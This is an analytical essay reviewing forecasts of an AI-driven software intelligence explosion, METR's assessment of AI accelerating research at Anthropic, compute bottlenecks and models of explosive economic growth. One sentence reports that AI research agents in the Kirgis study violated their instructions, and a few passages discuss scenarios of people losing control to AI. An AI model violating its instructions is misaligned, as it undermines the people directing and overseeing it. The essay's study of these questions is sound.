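In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined historical evidence on diminishing returns and concluded that the feedback could overcome them. A few months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how dramatic the result would be. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with thirty equally able copies, each thinking thirty times as fast, while the company's compute stays the same. That multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900, but they expect software progress to become only about eight times faster at first, with a range from two to 32, because the copies would duplicate work and compete for the computers that run experiments.

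Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the ratio, adjusted for the need for experiments, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from a measurement in computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because a more efficient method also lets a developer train a more capable model, and raised it to 4 to account for techniques that improve a model after its main training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines to try new ideas on, and to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen over time. They acknowledge that many of these adjustments rest on judgement, and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

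They give a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Surprisingly little of this comes from feedback, so the forecast depends mainly on the eightfold jump in the pace of software progress. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so a year of software progress at eight times the recent pace would bring four years' worth of AI progress, even with no further acceleration. The acceleration is also brief at their central values. They assume the ratio falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they put six to sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. If the limit is ten orders away, a ratio that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 before software has improved by two orders, and progress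 then begins to slow.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. Using the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan's group finds that each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. The model has efficiency reaching infinity at around 19 months, so it must break down soon after the 17-month point where the group stops using it.

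A λ of 1.40 is odd, because Jones's model normally keeps λ at or below 1. A higher value would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that data on past progress can determine ratios of this kind directly, but not λ and β separately. The uncertainty about λ matters less for whether growth accelerates than for how fast it does. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's central value, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months.

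Chan's group lists other reasons to doubt the estimates. Compute grew very quickly during the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more compute, in which case the true ratio would be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and including them would raise the ratio. Ho and Whitfill measure the number of researchers by counting the names on papers, which could skew the result in either direction.

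A more basic problem is that these models treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

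Capability and efficiency each have their own ratio, and the lower one decides the outcome. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He ran simulations with values from across these ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and including them could only lower the 49 per cent. Chan's group, citing a 2026 calibration by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the gains from AI assistance have not yet reached the threshold but are probably getting close.

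### The length of a round

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this follows from the choice to raise A to a power. If the speed of growth instead equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly, in line with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. In the smooth equations it is a narrow case, and a little duplicated work would prevent it.

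It stops being narrow when Ord drops the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, a developer must design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes six months, only four fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large each gain is.

For capability to reach infinity, the length of each round has to shrink towards zero. If the first round takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. Capability then becomes infinite within the year, even if each round adds only the same small amount. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described this in 1985 for computers that speed up their own development: if the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one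 year, the next six months, and so on, the process is complete after four years.

If no round can take less than a month, the rounds last 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on. Four rounds are complete after one year and sixteen after two. If each doubles capability, AI is 16 times as capable after the first year and about 65,000 times as capable after the second. This is extremely fast, but once capability doubles every month, the growth is only exponential. Even with no minimum length, capability would reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shrank quickly enough. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on, where each is six months divided by its place in the series, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity.

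It looks very likely that each round of AI improvement has some minimum length. Ord points out that designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and developing a better method for a model's main training takes months. The scaffolding around a model, the software that feeds it tasks and tools, can change in seconds, but an AI system that rebuilt only its scaffolding would soon run out of improvements. Training runs can currently last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord thinks the most plausible course is that progress starts at human speed, accelerates as the rounds get shorter, continues for a while as a much steeper exponential, and then levels off.

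His result also limits what a measurement can prove. Capability could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after without ever approaching an asymptote, although many readers of the economic models would call that pattern hyperbolic growth. Whether an asymptote lies ahead depends on the whole future course of the process, since returns could later rise or fall. Estimates of the ratio near 1 are therefore weak evidence for or against an asymptote.

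### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* came out in 2024, before most of these estimates. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Growth this fast and prolonged is rare, so the claim starts out implausible and its defenders need strong evidence. Showing that an explosion is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, is not much help. Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom did little more than this. Bostrom mentioned, for example, that an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, or that one clever programming insight might be enough. The first is plausible, but humanity already has the Library of Congress,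 and the second repeats the claim without giving evidence for it.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He expects machines that do research to face the same decline, because it comes from a shortage of easy ideas, which more capable researchers can't fix.

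Research does face diminishing returns, but the growth equation already accounts for them through β, so the dispute is about their size. Thorstad's best example, computer chips, even counts against his argument. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Sustaining that pace required an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or just over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the one-to-one ratio at which progress would start to accelerate if chips did the research. Had chips done the research, and got more of it done in proportion to their transistors, progress would have accelerated steeply. The comparison overstates the case for an intelligence explosion in one respect, because the figure for effort includes spending on laboratories and equipment, which AI software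 cannot supply. It still shows that an explosion is compatible with severe diminishing returns.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in a program become instantaneous and the rest stay as they are, the program runs only ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same tenfold limit for research if plentiful work on some tasks can never make up for scarce work on others. With the degree of substitution he uses, the limit is about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. Thorstad's conclusion still holds, because there is a limit and only further automation can raise it. But a 370-fold increase would still reasonably count as an explosion.

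His fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same space produces more heat, and new factories cost billions. Nobody on the other side denies that there are limits. Davidson and Houlden build them into their model, and Chan's group writes that the ratio must eventually fall below 1. The two sides disagree about how far away the limits are, and the evidence on this is poor. Davidson and Houlden concede that their estimate of six to sixteen orders of magnitude involves a fair amount of guesswork.

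Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A survey he cites found that in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

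Ord has a good answer for chess and Go, where players' strength is usually given in Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Since neither scale is obviously the right one, linear progress in Elo proves little. But this also weakens the claim that Thorstad is attacking, because "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning if nobody can say which scale to use. The model of AI labour avoids this problem by counting copies instead of measuring intelligence. Tadepalli's point about first-year students then applies again, and somebody has to show that more copies can do what cleverer ones would.

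### How much growth would be enough?

Thorstad concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. He is right about unlimited growth, and Ord's later work on the length of rounds has strengthened the case. But unlimited growth may not be what people should worry about. Ord himself replies that if automation made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else about its course, each year would bring a decade of progress. If a parliament took three years to pass a law and bring it into force, AI would make thirty years of progress in that time. Progress would then outrun people's capacity to adjust, which is the second condition for a break, without any acceleration after the first jump.

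The growth also does not have to cover an astronomical range. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the software and has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is three orders of magnitude, the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, and the first ChatGPT. By an estimate they use from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, six orders of magnitude could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million that are well beyond it, each thinking four times as fast as before.

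Thorstad could fairly answer that these are orders of magnitude of compute, and that he has already explained why intelligence does not keep pace with it. He also points out that defenders who settle for slower growth or less powerful machines can no longer rely on Bostrom's scenario, in which superintelligence arrives so quickly that a single project could dominate the world before anyone reacts. With more time, rival developers can catch up and the public can learn what is happening. Anyone who argues from a limited acceleration therefore has to explain separately how people would lose control to machines that are powerful but not unimaginably so.

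## Is AI research already accelerating itself?

The models described so far depend on numbers that nobody had measured inside an AI company. Two studies from late 2026 begin to supply them. In September, a group of economists and AI researchers estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. The two estimates are compatible because AI can speed up progress for a while even if the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

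### The loop and its threshold

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a tool that helps to improve itself to a laboratory with no human researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a narrower question, whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

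Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. One measure of algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. The amount needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026.

To judge the strength of the loop they use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. In simplified notation, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

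a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of algorithmic discovery, with capabilities held fixed. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The elasticity b measures how much discovery speeds up when capabilities rise by 1 per cent, and c measures how much capabilities rise when efficiency does. The sum is the total elasticity, which serves as the exponent r in the growth equation.

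Suppose a is 0.4 and c is 0.5. If b is 1, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing. If b is 1.5, the total is 1.15, and progress accelerates. Because b and c multiply, even a model that is very good at research adds little if better algorithms hardly improve the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI derives from the results of many standard tests. In Epoch's data, each extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute, which can come from more chips or better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that 1 per cent more effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency.

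The threshold follows from these figures. If a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 per cent more productive, the extra research makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which raises the score by another point. If the productivity gain is smaller, each cycle adds less than the one before. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if adopting the newer model had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

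The actual gain was probably smaller than 15 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

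Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it also comes from staff using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest figure could be higher.

The threshold is no more certain. The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only a model's main training. A 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the same 9 per cent is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. The calibration is useful for identifying what companies need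 to measure, but it can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine how useful AI is in the wider economy. Algorithmic progress can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. Models could keep getting better at writing programs and proving theorems while remaining mediocre at running a hospital. The group expects the fastest gains in tasks where a system can easily check its answers, such as software, games and mathematics.

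Even within AI research, AI could help with some tasks much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no compute, the total would fall by only about half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls.

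A narrow acceleration could lead to AI that can do most intellectual work, the first condition for an irreversible break, though it would not meet that condition by itself. The group suggests that a system optimizing for higher benchmark scores might find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while in use, and either would help in almost every field.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested how far current AI systems are from doing research that has no clear right answer. The agents were given questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. They worked with general-purpose software not tailored to the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed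 what the agents wrote.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues also read the full logs and found that some agents had violated their instructions.

Two cases can't show much about AI research in general, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who answers it differently. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions. Still, the result suggests that by the summer of 2026 agents could carry out the practical work of a study but were far from reliable enough to decide what it should show.

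### Time horizons and company figures

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's early 2026 update to calculate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. On that view, much of the faster growth came from spending on this newer kind of training, and companies can increase that spending quickly only while it is small.

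Time horizons can no longer show whether progress has sped up further. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. This limit also makes forecasts harder to check. By some tentative extrapolations in the September paper by Chan and colleagues, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take people months. The group left open whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

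AI companies' own figures are clearly rising. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

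In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, so an error in their judgement could affect the whole series. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the help, but the share could still be small if it started out tiny. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI itself rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement for the first time.

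Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are especially unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such gains. A 2025 trial had found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

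Outsiders have little data to check these figures against. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no leading AI company systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its progress comes from AI's ideas. They also found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

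### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's November study is the best attempt so far to get past this problem. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access to their models.

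The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica reports its tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

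Doubling the pace of AI progress would require an even larger change in the research itself. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI help speeds up only research, while progress also depends on chips and data. If software accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and compute keeps contributing as much as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Because of diminishing returns, research effort has to more than triple to achieve this.

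The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention two more of METR's caveats. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, which would make the recent gain look too large. The caveat about tasks matters more, because an acceleration limited to such tasks would produce this same pattern.

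Readers also have to take much of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also employs Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the September paper, so the two estimates are less independent than they look.

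Anthropic's earlier estimates did not reach a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

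Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when overall capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public share offering documents, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

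### Does the acceleration compound?

Anthropic's threshold is about how fast progress is, while Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about whether it would keep speeding up without outside help, so a company could meet either one and fail the other. A coding tool that tripled researchers' output and then never improved would speed up progress at first, but the pace would gradually fall back as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic was also still adding chips and staff, which could keep improving its models, and so the help those models give researchers, even if the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself.

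The public evidence shows no general change of pace. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same rate as before, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading. Those models do weaken it, but outsiders can't test them, and the figure of 1.4 for a wider set of companies suggests that Anthropic may be unusual.

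Employees report far larger gains than METR found in the models. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. Such a doubling would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scores no more than four or five points higher. But METR distrusts such self-reports, and a person who finishes tasks 12 times as fast may spend the time saved on less important tasks, so the doubling in the pace of progress is the better guide.

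People also still do the parts of the work that are hardest to delegate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that by the end of November, AI agents were writing code, running experiments and, in some projects, proposing and testing their own ideas, while people set priorities and judged which results to pursue. McCandlish reads METR's report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

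The size of this human share sets the limit that Tadepalli calculates for a research team with unlimited AI help:

maximum output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. The earlier figure of 370 times L applies when AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks. If it can do only half, the maximum is about six times L. A company could therefore speed up a lot early on and still be limited by the tasks that need humans, unless AI kept taking on new kinds of task.

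### Is compute a bottleneck?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and working faster does not give them more computers. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models. The rest went to experiments and to other training that never directly became part of a product. If AI agents generated ten times as many experiments, most might have to wait for computing time.

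In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. It is high if a laboratory with more researchers can manage with fewer chips, and zero if it needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so AI labour could speed up research without a matching increase in chips. In their other model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

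The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. If a method that works in a small model also works in a large one, agents can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If many improvements appear only at full scale, each test takes a great deal of compute, and more as models grow. Whitfill and Wu had too little data to tell which is true, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

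Gundlach and colleagues later found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models, with much smaller gains for small ones, which gives some support to the view that compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit it. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody could use until more chips arrived. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may result from growing compute, because developers who expect bigger machines look for methods that suit them. If chips became scarce, researchers might look harder for methods that work on a small scale, and find them.

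The world's stock of AI computing power is currently growing about 3.3-fold a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is evidence against an early halt, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and evidence from a company whose compute keeps growing can't show what would happen if the growth stopped. A direct test would randomly give some research teams extra staff and others extra compute, then compare what they achieved. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

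## Would rapid progress in AI transform the whole economy?

An AI company could double the speed of its own research while little changed outside the company. The second condition for an irreversible break is that AI progress or its adoption outruns people's capacity to adjust. To meet it, faster progress would have to reach the hospitals, farms, building sites and ministries where most people work before laws, firms and schools caught up. An acceleration confined to narrow capabilities such as coding might never reach those workplaces.

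Economists mostly study this as a question about growth. The richest economies have grown by 2 or 3 per cent a year for generations, and some economists think AI could push the rate to 30 per cent or more. Growth is an imperfect guide to whether humans still direct development, because a country could keep its elected government while growing that fast, or lose it without growing at all. Growth is still worth studying, because output is much easier to measure than control, and few institutions could keep up with an economy that doubled every three years.

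### Output that buys its own workers

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as is typical in today's leading economies. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three.

The argument for explosive growth is that AI could stop the supply of workers from limiting growth. Today, a country that saves more can build more machines, but each new machine eventually adds less because there are too few people to run it. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, a growing economy could build more of them too, and their output would pay for still more machines.

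In such an economy, a simple equation gives the growth rate:

growth rate = s × B − d

Here s is the share of output that people invest, B is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy and assume that s is 20 per cent and d is 5 per cent. They also assume that each dollar of yearly output takes $2.50 worth of machines, which makes B equal to 0.4. The growth rate is then 3 per cent a year, no higher than in the past.

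So replacing workers removes a limit on growth without necessarily making growth explosive. If people invested half of output, the growth rate would be 15 per cent. If each dollar's worth of machines also became twice as productive, it would be 35 per cent. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) likewise states that a fully automated economy would grow at a constant rate if technology stayed fixed, and that this rate would rise over time only if technology advanced.

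Better ideas would supply that advance. Everyone can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, but if some of the extra machines do research and improve the designs, output more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, though they stressed that bottlenecks might prevent it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production alone would have a dramatic effect, because machines could then make copies of themselves. The size of the effect depends on how long copying takes. Machines that could copy themselves in a year, and did nothing else, would double in number every year.

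Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought economic growth of 30 per cent a year was plausible this century if AI could replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed a dozen arguments on both sides and gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

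They also complain, fairly, that many objections contain no numbers. A critic may say that land, energy or the laws of physics will stop growth, but not at what level of output. If the limit is a hundred times present output, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would take almost 18 years to reach it, and those years would change the world more than the last century did.

### When research and money reinforce each other

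The models of AI research in the previous sections hold the rest of the economy constant. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include it in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They describe a technological feedback, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

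With a single technology, a simplified version of the condition is

T + E > β

T is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in the technology directly raises useful research. E is the further percentage rise from spending part of the extra output on research. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E is zero, T is the same as λ in the software model, and the condition is again that λ must exceed β. With T at 0.6 and β at 0.7, software research alone would slow down. An E of 0.2 would bring the total to 0.8, and research would accelerate.

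Progress can also accelerate across several fields together when it would slow down in each field alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that after allowing for diminishing returns, a 1 per cent gain in software eventually leads to a further gain of 0.8 per cent in software and 0.4 per cent in chips. A 1 per cent gain in chips leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent in chips and 0.3 per cent in software. In isolation, each field's gains shrink, with software gaining 1 per cent, then 0.8, then 0.64. But if both fields start with a 1 per cent gain and each adds to the other's progress, software gains 1.1 per cent in the next round, then 1.18, then 1.26, and the gains in chips also grow. A study of software alone could therefore miss an explosion.

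In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with only 5 per cent of research in other sectors, leads to infinite output within six years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated, which no company had achieved as of late 2026. Toby Ord's point about the length of rounds applies even more strongly here, since the economic feedback runs through chip factories that take years to build. Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, and most of the disagreement among economists is about whether it would.

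### What past acceleration can show

No large economy has sustained growth close to 30 per cent a year. Those who take the possibility seriously reply that nobody had seen 3 per cent before 1700 either, and that growth has sped up enormously over the long run.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. A larger population contains more inventors, and everybody can use what one of them invents. In a poor farming society, better techniques fed more people, who then invented more. Population should therefore grow faster the larger it gets, and Kremer found roughly this pattern from prehistory to the middle of the twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas,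 Australia and Tasmania. The test is clever, but four cases are too few to rule out other causes, such as Eurasia's greater number of plants and animals suited to farming.

The economist Robin Hanson described past growth as a series of jumps rather than the smooth curve Kremer saw. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by foraging, every 900 years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry took hold. Farming therefore sped growth up by a factor of roughly 250, and industry by a factor of about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But Hanson had only two past jumps to study, and they don't show when a third would come or what would cause it. The figures for early periods are also little better than guesses, because nobody counted people or output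 before the first states did.

The 1960 population model that David Thorstad cites as a hyperbola that failed came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, covering almost two thousand years, to the formula

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Along this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date, which they gave as Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the data very well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

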